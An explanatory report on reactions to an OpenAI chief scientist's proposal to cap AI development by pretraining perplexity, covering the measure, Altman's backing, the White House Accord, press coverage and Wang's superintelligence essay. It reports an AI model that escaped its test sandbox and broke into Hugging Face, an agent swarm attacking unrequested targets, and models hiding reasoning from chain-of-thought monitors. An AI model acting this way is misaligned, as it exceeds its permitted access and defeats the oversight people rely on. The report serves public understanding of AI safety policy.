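# Reactions to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development by perplexity

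## What did OpenAI's chief scientist propose?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* is an essay that Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, published on 22 November 2026. It contains a disclosure and a proposal. The disclosure is a set of internal measurements, going back to the model behind the first ChatGPT, of how well OpenAI's language models predict text. The proposal is that the companies developing the most capable models agree on limits that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor such models better. The limits would rest partly on the same measure of prediction, which goes by the name of perplexity. (It has no connection with the search company Perplexity.)

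Pachocki joined a debate about pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had opened the debate in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting global coordination. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably. Pachocki offered a way to measure the pace of AI, which the debate had lacked according to KIberblick's *OpenAI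 will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German AI site.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Laboratories use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so scores are harder to compare. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Parameter Golf*, a blog post about a model-building contest, uses the example "The president signed the". A good model assigns a high probability to "bill" or "order" next and almost no probability to "banana".

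Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. All later training is post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. OpenAI reports the perplexity of the base model, so reinforcement learning does not affect it.

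A fair test of prediction needs text the model has never seen, because a model could score well on text it was trained on by memorizing it. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the model on this held-out data.

The figures OpenAI published are log-perplexities, which machine-learning researchers also call cross-entropy loss or, when they speak of base models, pretraining loss. To compute one, take each token in the held-out text, look up the probability the model gave to that token just before it appeared, take minus the logarithm of that probability, and average over all the tokens:

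log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the held-out text is the code "for i in range" and the model has already been given "for", leaving three tokens to predict. If the model gives "i" a probability of 0.25, "in" 0.8 and "range" 0.5, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693. They add up to 2.303, an average of about 0.77. Plain perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely options at each step. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises perplexity sharply. If the model had given "i" a probability of only 0.01, the average would have been 1.84.

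Log-perplexity also measures compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a theorem that lets a predictor serve as a compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, a coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so tokens the model expected take up little space. Dividing a log-perplexity in natural logarithms by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits per token, which gives about 1.1 for the three-token example.

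### Why Pachocki wants to use it as a gauge

The essay's main argument starts from this equivalence. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. From a distance, he adds, AI can still look like ordinary software, with many separate techniques for separate abilities. He calls progress on compression "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge" in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

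The obvious alternative is to track benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. According to KIberblick, Pachocki objects that models soon solve nearly everything in a benchmark, after which scores no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Perplexity has stayed the same measure for years, and in his view it has reliably signaled new abilities. OpenAI's researchers had previously raised another problem with benchmarks. Public test questions, or close variants of them, end up in the web text that models train on, so a rising score may reflect memory. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind that model therefore switched from public benchmarks to private held-out data.

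Pachocki adds that perplexity would work as a gauge no matter how much of the development process AI has automated. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the number of researchers or hours of human work will be a poor measure of how fast a laboratory is moving. A base model's score on held-out text doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems found the improvement.

Whether this is the "main" way is open to question, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, got much of their ability from post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a long commentary on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although they are almost three years apart and few users would call them equals. Pachocki, however, credits GPT-4's level of prediction with making written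 reasoning usable in the first place, which gave later reasoning models something to build on. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. On this view, the quality of prediction limits what later training can draw out, so low perplexity indicates potential more than finished skill. That is a weaker claim than "main way", though it may be enough for a safety limit.

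### The published figures

OpenAI published scores for 13 models. Pachocki links a few values to particular abilities. The table lists his approximate figures, as KIberblick and Davidmanheim report them, and the plain perplexity calculated from each.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Plain perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.69 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
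| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.48 | Usable written reasoning; the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | about 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet tied to a model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

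The conversion to plain perplexity depends on which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka says the chart shows the average negative natural logarithm, which is also the usual convention for cross-entropy loss. If so, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 converts to a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, and the other model's score of 0.76 converts to 2.14. With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69.

Between 0.99 and 0.76, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%. The same held-out text would compress to about 1.10 bits per token instead of 1.43, a saving of 23%. Pachocki argues that gains of this size, spread over all the text a model can handle, have accompanied the step from a chatbot to a system that produces new mathematics. He got the window of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress. It includes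 the value at which plain perplexity equals 2, where the model is on average as unsure as someone calling a coin toss, but that value has no special mathematical significance. He writes that he does not know what abilities will appear in the window and that developers may not be testing for them today.

The list of abilities was compiled afterwards. It shows that several important abilities appeared as perplexity fell, but it cannot be used to predict from a perplexity score which ability will come next, and it has too few entries to show that abilities appear at thresholds at all.

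All of the scores come from testing models on a fixed held-out dataset taken from OpenAI's own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The GPT-4.5 team had earlier tested on the company's "monorepo", the single repository that holds its code, according to Weights & Biases. Private code makes good held-out data because it is not on the public web, where a model could have trained on it. But a score of 0.76 measures only how well a model predicts what is in OpenAI's repository, and scores for novels, legal contracts or chemistry papers would be different. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. The curve drops steeply in 2026, and some researchers doubt that its shape is entirely real.

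Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Kaplan, who works for one of those competitors, agrees that laboratories rarely share such data.

### The common limits

In a few sentences near the end of the essay, Pachocki asks for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He describes an industry standard that would set a first limit on development, using a key metric that every laboratory can track, and specify what the laboratories have to achieve before they go past it. He hopes that further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

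Besides the limits, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. The agreement would include common transparency rules and joint attempts to find flaws in each other's safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough. This part of the proposal has attracted less attention, though it would apply even if no laboratory ever stopped at a limit.

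His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and people or other models can read it for signs that something is wrong. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay from 6 September, explains why OpenAI came to depend on this monitoring. The company trained its models on the outcome of their reasoning and tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gave a model no direct incentive to leave a bad aim out of what it wrote. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users largely so that it could keep training models this way.

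The September essay also explains why the method is becoming less effective. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

The effect of pretraining explains why Pachocki would tie a limit on perplexity to progress in monitoring. As log-perplexity falls, a base model can do more reasoning without writing it out, so a smaller share of its work is visible to a monitor that reads the chain of thought. OpenAI reported evidence for this on 10 November. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI's researchers found that models' ability to do complex reasoning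 without a visible chain of thought kept rising as pretraining loss fell. On this view, perplexity is a rough gauge of both a model's capability and how badly chain-of-thought monitoring is failing. This seems a firmer reason for tying the limit to monitoring than the list of past abilities, because it includes a mechanism.

Pachocki has described a possible replacement in general terms. In *An Alien Mind*, he hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity. OpenAI was pursuing such ideas in September, but he did not describe any of them as ready.

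### Why 2027

Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, Huxiu reports. When the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Years of gradual improvement in the score had led to a sudden change in what the models could do.

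He thinks something similar could happen to AI research. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports his view that we could "conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which is more careful wording than some of the headlines used. Unlike a breakthrough in geometry, a breakthrough in pretraining yields a model with lower perplexity, which may then be better at finding the next breakthrough. This loop is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Pachocki expects that work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on monitoring could hardly keep up.

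There are signs that the loop has started. Four days before the essay, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Huxiu reports that some researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model, traced key insights to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Both facts are as consistent with a gradual speed-up as with an avalanche. The analogy with mathematics is also imperfect, because a computer can check a finished proof, while testing a new idea about pretraining requires training runs that take time and a great deal of computing power. Pachocki claims only that an avalanche in 2027 is possible and worth preparing for, and the comparison supports that claim.

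### Weaknesses he admits and questions he leaves open

The essay lists four problems with the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) restate them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

- Scores are hard to compare across laboratories. Each tests on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 on its own code cannot stand next to a figure from Google or Anthropic.
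- Perplexity is detached from any particular task. A regulator who learns that a model has reached 0.75 has not learned whether it can break into a power grid.
- Progress after pretraining does not show up. Reasoning in a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity where it was.
- Nobody knows how low the number can go.

Part of any text is unpredictable even in principle. For example, no model could predict every variable name a programmer will choose. Log-perplexity therefore has a minimum above zero, and the same reduction means more when a model is close to that minimum. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a model that went from 0.76 to 0.68 would have removed half of the error that could be removed. If the minimum were 0.30, the same reduction would remove only about 17%. A laboratory that has to choose a limit without knowing the minimum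 cannot say how large a jump the limit is meant to prevent.

Of the four weaknesses, the most serious for a limit based on perplexity alone is that perplexity does not capture gains from post-training. A laboratory could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still make the model more capable. Pachocki's "other measurements" are presumably meant to cover this, but he does not say what they are.

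Pachocki also does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, a report for the technology site The Next Web. He gives 0.68 to 0.70 only as the range where he expects new abilities, not as the proposed limit. He offers a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone but sets no test for whether a new monitor is good enough. According to Davidmanheim, three OpenAI employees said on the day of publication that the company was not making a specific proposal.

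How far the laboratories would act together is not settled. Pachocki writes of a joint effort and an industry standard. Two weeks later, Kaplan restated the proposal as limits that each laboratory could adopt individually. The difference may matter legally, because Amodei had already warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

The essay also does not name anyone to judge whether a laboratory has crossed a limit or met a milestone, as Larsen and colleagues note. In September, Pachocki had suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety bars of this kind. In November, he did not choose among them, and he proposed no penalty for breaking the commitment.

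## How did Sam Altman present the proposal, and how did the press report it?

Sam Altman backed Pachocki's essay on X nine minutes after Pachocki announced it there at 17:03 UTC on 22 November. Altman had presumably read it in advance. The times come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode when each was posted.

### What Altman wrote

Altman opened by calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". He said that OpenAI was providing a lot of transparency into its pretraining and that it hoped the field could agree to common limits. He thought this would be "very wise" and would help ensure safety and control.

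Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces the post and, after an ellipsis, a passage about an agreement that AI companies had signed at the White House in September. According to the passage, the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and a discussion about perplexity could further those goals. The passage appears under Altman's name, but he was probably quoting Pachocki, since one phrase in it is a link, which is normal in an essay on a website but unusual in a post on X.

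Pachocki and Altman used "we" and "I" differently. In the announcement embedded in Stanciuc's Next Web report, Pachocki wrote that "we" had decided to be more open about pretraining and that "I" argue for common limits. He mostly keeps to this division in his essay, where the measurements are "ours" and the proposal is his own, although he adds that "we at OpenAI" hope to move towards a shared scientific basis for pacing. On this reading, the company released the data and its chief scientist proposed the limits. Altman was less careful. In his post, the "we" who are providing transparency also hope for common limits, which attributes the hope to OpenAI.

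### The White House Accord

The September agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord is about today's most capable models and not only about future AI far beyond human ability.

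Under the accord, companies that train and deploy such models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
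- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards and best practices. Altman invokes this promise in the passage from his post.

Reporting perplexity would fit easily into this scheme. The first layer covers monitoring capabilities during training, when a developer already computes log-perplexity on held-out data. An outside auditor could check the figure and so partly fill the role of judge, which Pachocki's essay does not assign to anyone. The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on which text to test on and how to report the result.

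A limit is harder to fit into the four layers, which all concern how a company monitors its models and corrects problems. In Mascellino's account, none of them sets a capability level at which training must stop. An auditor who found that a company's controls worked perfectly would have no reason to object to a model with a log-perplexity of 0.60. The six companies could agree on a threshold at one of their meetings and call it a standard, but that would be a new agreement, and much more burdensome for them than the one they signed.

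It would also lack legal force. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, Mascellino notes, and Trump described it as morally binding while telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Pressing ahead is hard to reconcile with a limit on training. The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering this. Even then, the law would cover only internal controls, audits and board oversight unless someone added a threshold. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

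So the accord gives the leading American laboratories a reason to meet and a promise to work on standards. In the passage from his post, Altman claims little more than this, since he mentions only a "discussion" about perplexity.

### Is the proposal OpenAI policy?

On 22 November, Altman did not commit OpenAI to anything new. The company had already published the figures, and although he hoped the field would agree on limits, he did not promise that OpenAI would observe one if the others refused. The next day, Abu-Fadel (2026) correctly concluded in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, an article on the journalism site Media Copilot, that Altman's praise does not establish that OpenAI has adopted the proposal as company policy. Statements by OpenAI employees on 22 November that the company was making no specific proposal support this conclusion.

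Altman had earlier said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Stanciuc recalls the remark and notes that Pachocki has made the same point. If they are right, a laboratory that believes models below a certain perplexity are unsafe without better monitoring should stop there whether or not others do. A company could consistently keep stricter rules of its own and also want a common minimum, because its own restraint does not stop others from building a dangerous model. But one would then expect OpenAI to state its own rule when appealing for a common one, and on 22 November it gave no rule of its own in terms of perplexity.

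Eight days later, on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. Pachocki had signed his essay alone, and OpenAI filed it under research and safety. The new statement carries the names of Altman, Brockman "and OpenAI", and the company filed it under company announcements. From this point it is fair to say that OpenAI, and not only its chief scientist, wants limits.

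The kind of limits proposed is less clear. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the statement, quotes the statement's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold. The second principle is close to Pachocki's idea of a milestone that unlocks the next step. The first is new because it ties the limit to human ability. In an accompanying post on X, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman wrote that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow".

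Perplexity does not fit the first principle very well. Downes notes that OpenAI calls it a standard for measuring progress, but OpenAI's scores compare its models with one another, not with people. A log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's own code does not by itself show how much smarter than a person the finished model will be. To apply a limit "relative to people", the company would need another way to convert a perplexity score into a distance from human ability.

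OpenAI's reason for limiting capability even if alignment goes well is also more general than Pachocki's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the worry that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Pachocki argued for a limit because monitoring is falling behind, and better monitoring would in principle solve that problem. The 30 November argument would still apply to an AI that shows no sign of bad aims, if people could no longer follow what it was doing. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

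Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far if the conditions for raising a limit are specific and someone other than the developer decides whether they have been met. A speed limit that the authorities raise after improving a road is still a speed limit. But if each laboratory decides for itself when its confidence has grown enough, Downes has a point, because it could raise the limit whenever it wanted to proceed.

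In its summary, OpenAI describes the statement as proposing "a starting point for shared AI safety standards", so the proposal was not yet a rule. By the end of November, OpenAI's policy was to seek shared limits, but the published accounts don't indicate a perplexity score at which the company would stop its own training.

### The slowdown in August

But OpenAI had already slowed its own development three months earlier, without waiting for an agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable unreleased prototype on an internal test of hacking ability. It had switched off the usual safety restrictions to see what the models could do at their most dangerous. The system found an unknown security flaw, escaped from its closed test environment and reached the internet instead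 of solving the test as intended. It then probed the AI platform Hugging Face for about four and a half days before breaking in.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next-generation model, code-named Astra, might have crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It suspended Astra's training. On 18 August, it announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Altman said, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

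OpenAI took these measures alone and to its own disadvantage, so its actions in August fit Altman's Dreamforce principle better than its actions in November. Writing about the statement of 30 November, Landymore says that the head of one of the biggest AI laboratories is worried that AI is moving too fast, and jokes, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Altman had done something about it in August, but the pause was temporary, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra was already OpenAI's newest large model.

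OpenAI took the August measures in response to a security failure and a threshold for what a model can do in cyberattacks. So it did have a limit of its own by then, but a perplexity limit would instead be based on how well a model predicts text. A threshold for a particular danger is easier to interpret because it is tied to a specific harm. But someone has to anticipate the danger and build a test for it, and Pachocki worries that models may soon acquire transformative abilities that nobody is testing for.

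Monitoring perplexity would also have missed part of the slowdown. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which does not affect a base model's score, so OpenAI's scores would not have shown that it had paused this work or started it again. Holding back a large pretraining run would eventually have shown up as a longer wait for the next lower score. If the laboratories want to verify a pause like the one in August, they will need to look at more than base models.

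### The press coverage

The first reports mostly attributed the proposal correctly, to OpenAI's chief scientist. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, opened with both parts of the idea, common limits and a common metric, and attributed them to him "in a proposal backed by CEO Sam Altman". Bloomberg's story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), opened with the condition attached to the limits, that companies would hold back until researchers have better ways to understand and monitor the models. Its subheading mentioned perplexity as a possible partial basis for the limits. Bloomberg's opening better explains the purpose of the limits, while Reuters's is closer to what most of the essay is about.

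"Backed" is accurate, but it doesn't specify whether Altman only supports the idea or has adopted it for OpenAI. Reuters did not address that question. The version of its story on the news site bdnews24 reports that Pachocki and Altman wanted the whole industry to accept limits, and it quotes no one else.

At The Next Web, Stanciuc led with the appeal to competitors, which is probably the most useful angle, because limits of this kind depend on whether rivals accept them. Stanciuc also writes of the falling scores that "Each drop bought new skills", which is too strong because it implies that lower perplexity caused the new abilities. Pachocki only listed abilities that appeared alongside lower perplexity.

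KIberblick took Altman's praise from TechCrunch's article of 22 November, and Abu-Fadel used the article as a main source. According to Abu-Fadel, TechCrunch cited a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation concerns the companies' conduct in general and doesn't address whether perplexity is a good basis for a limit.

Some headlines credited Pachocki's proposal to OpenAI. KIberblick's says that OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity, although the article itself credits Pachocki. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* also credits the company, and it makes the forecast more definite. Its full headline has OpenAI warning of major breakthroughs "By 2027", which Pachocki had called only conceivable. After 30 November, crediting the company was accurate. The Next Web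 credited "OpenAI's chief scientist" in its first headline and OpenAI in its second, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), in line with the signatures on the document each one reported.

The metric's name caused some confusion with the search company Perplexity, and bdnews24 even filed the Reuters story under the topic "Perplexity AI".

Abu-Fadel's article at Media Copilot was the most explicit about the proposal's status. It tells other reporters to present the idea as a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, not as an agreed industry standard, and notes that TechCrunch does not report any other laboratory agreeing to adopt perplexity. Media Copilot drafts such articles with AI and has human editors revise them, but the caption at the top of the page still says that rival laboratories "appear to be independently eyeing the same metric". The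 picture, which the site credits to ChatGPT, shows two companies' conference rooms with matching gauges on their screens.

The caption does not directly contradict the text, since a laboratory could eye a metric without agreeing to use it. But the article contains no evidence that any rival was eyeing perplexity, and the caption seems to describe the illustration. A reader who saw only the picture and the caption would think the industry was already converging on perplexity. The article later says that the next thing to watch is whether other laboratories engage with Pachocki's idea at all.

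## Was Alexandr Wang's warning a response to OpenAI?

Alexandr Wang's warning was probably not a response to OpenAI. His essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", was about a mathematical proof that had come out two days before, and published accounts of the essay contain no reference to OpenAI's proposal. Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, did have time to read Pachocki's essay first. He posted his own on X at 22:50 UTC on 22 November, going by the post's identification number, almost six hours after Pachocki had announced his there.

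Wang joined Meta in June 2025, when the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the data company he had founded. He now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which aims to build the technology he warned about. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that The Next Web counted more than 8 million views of the essay in half a day.

### What Wang argued

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function linked to the distribution of the prime numbers. Sola (2026), in *Superintelligence*, a French commentary on Wang's essay, reports that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library confirmed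 that the code proves the right statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

Some reports on Wang's essay were out of date. In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked Alpöge's work, although it had been checked two days earlier. Giella also presented Wang's forecast as dependent on the outcome of a check.

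Wang thought no human achievement matched the proof for intellectual power, and he called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He recalled that models were doing well in mathematics contests at the end of 2024 and had since progressed to writing code, finding security flaws and working as agents. He reasoned that if a model can now help settle one of the hardest problems people have ever posed, the remaining obstacles in other fields are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not a lack of intelligence. AI research is one of those fields, so he expects models to become able to automate all of it and improve themselves. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, adds that he expects research in biology, weapons and economics to speed up as well.

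Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over an AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also warned that research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor. He accused parts of the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted technology that gives people more agency, and thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to get there.

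This argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to everything else. Sola objects that a computer can check a proof, while a health policy has to work on real bodies and through real institutions, and that human activities can't all be ranked on a single scale of intellectual difficulty. Self-improving AI would also need chips, energy and time for experiments. Wang partly concedes this by listing experimentation among the remaining obstacles, though he seems to think it a smaller one than intelligence was.

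There is more direct evidence about AI research than a theorem. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast by October, probably mainly because of AI, with a range from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. A doubling is well short of the full automation Wang expects, but it makes his concern about self-improvement reasonable even setting aside the Riemann hypothesis.

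### Why it does not read as a reply

Wang's essay received wide coverage on 23 November, and several reports quote it at length. Lichtenberg, Sunil, Giella and Sola do not report Wang mentioning OpenAI, Pachocki, perplexity or a limit on training. Neither does The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), which summarizes his whole argument. A response from Meta's AI chief to a rival's proposal on the day it appeared would have been newsworthy, so it is unlikely that all of these reporters would have left it out.

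Wang may have been alluding to Pachocki's 6 September essay, *An Alien Mind*, when he wrote that the proof had come about with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". But people often compare AI to an alien mind. Even if Wang meant the allusion, it would be to Pachocki's account of why monitoring is getting harder, not to his proposal for limits based on perplexity.

The two essays probably have a common cause. Kahn writes that Pachocki was also responding, at least partly, to the Riemann news. If so, Wang and Pachocki reacted to the same event on the same weekend, which would explain the timing and the shared subject even if neither was answering the other. The proof explains Wang's essay rather well, but it cannot explain all of Pachocki's, since OpenAI had published its findings on pretraining loss and hidden reasoning ten days before Alpöge's announcement.

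Wang had also voiced similar concerns about safety at least ten weeks before OpenAI published its figures. On 13 September, while technology executives were responding to Amodei's call for pacing, he said that AI capabilities were accelerating and that the industry should proceed with care, according to 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial news service. He called alignment central to Meta's promise of AI that benefits everyone, because people must be able to trust a powerful AI to pursue their goals without unwanted side effects.

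Pachocki wants to limit how good base models become at prediction, because he thinks their intelligence comes mainly from that ability. Wang thinks that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle. If he is right, a company could keep its base model at today's perplexity and still extend the model's abilities to new fields by supplying the missing know-how, tools and experiments. That would be a reason to doubt that a perplexity limit is enough.

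Wang's fear of an AI a thousand times smarter than people is closer to OpenAI's statement of 30 November, whose limits are "relative to people", but OpenAI made that statement eight days after his essay.

### How Meta and OpenAI came to be paired

Commentators nevertheless read the two essays together as a sign of momentum for pacing, and the Foreign Policy Journal wrote that the companies "align" on industry-wide limits. This reading is understandable, because senior figures at two of the largest AI developers had written about recursive self-improvement within six hours of each other. Both thought the coming year could be decisive, and both addressed the industry as a whole.

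But "align" is too strong a word. To agree with OpenAI on limits, Meta would have to accept a level of capability that it will not pass until it has met a condition. Wang does not name a level or a condition, and he does not offer Meta's own perplexity scores. The closest he comes to a policy is saying that the industry must "start thinking through how we progress thoughtfully", which commits Meta to very little.

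The word "unconstrained" suggests that he would accept some constraint on self-improvement, but it rules out almost nothing. A laboratory could let AI systems run all of its research, ask one person to approve each new model, and still say that its process was not fully unconstrained.

Readers can easily mistake a post for a response to another from the same day. Giella lists Elon Musk's post about SpaceX's plans to use a lot of superintelligence among the reactions to Wang's warning, but the posts' identification numbers show that Musk posted almost two hours before Wang's essay appeared.

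Other readers did not connect Wang's warning with Pachocki. The political commentator Megyn Kelly, whose post Lichtenberg quotes, listed similar warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and Musk. She left out the essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published that same Sunday. Don't Worry About the Vase asks Anthropic and Google by name to publish their perplexity scores, but includes Meta only among "other frontier or aspiring frontier labs". It would be odd not to name Meta if it had already agreed with OpenAI.

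### The backlash and Wang's clarification

The political reactions went well beyond what Pachocki had proposed. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called Wang's post "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the laboratories from handing control to machines. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She had already supported a bill for such a ban, according to Giella. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, said the time to change course was now.

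These critics wanted government action rather than an agreement among companies. Unlike Pachocki's limits, a ban would stay in place after monitoring improved. Favreau also seems to have read the essay as an announcement that the laboratories were about to give away control, although Wang had argued against doing so.

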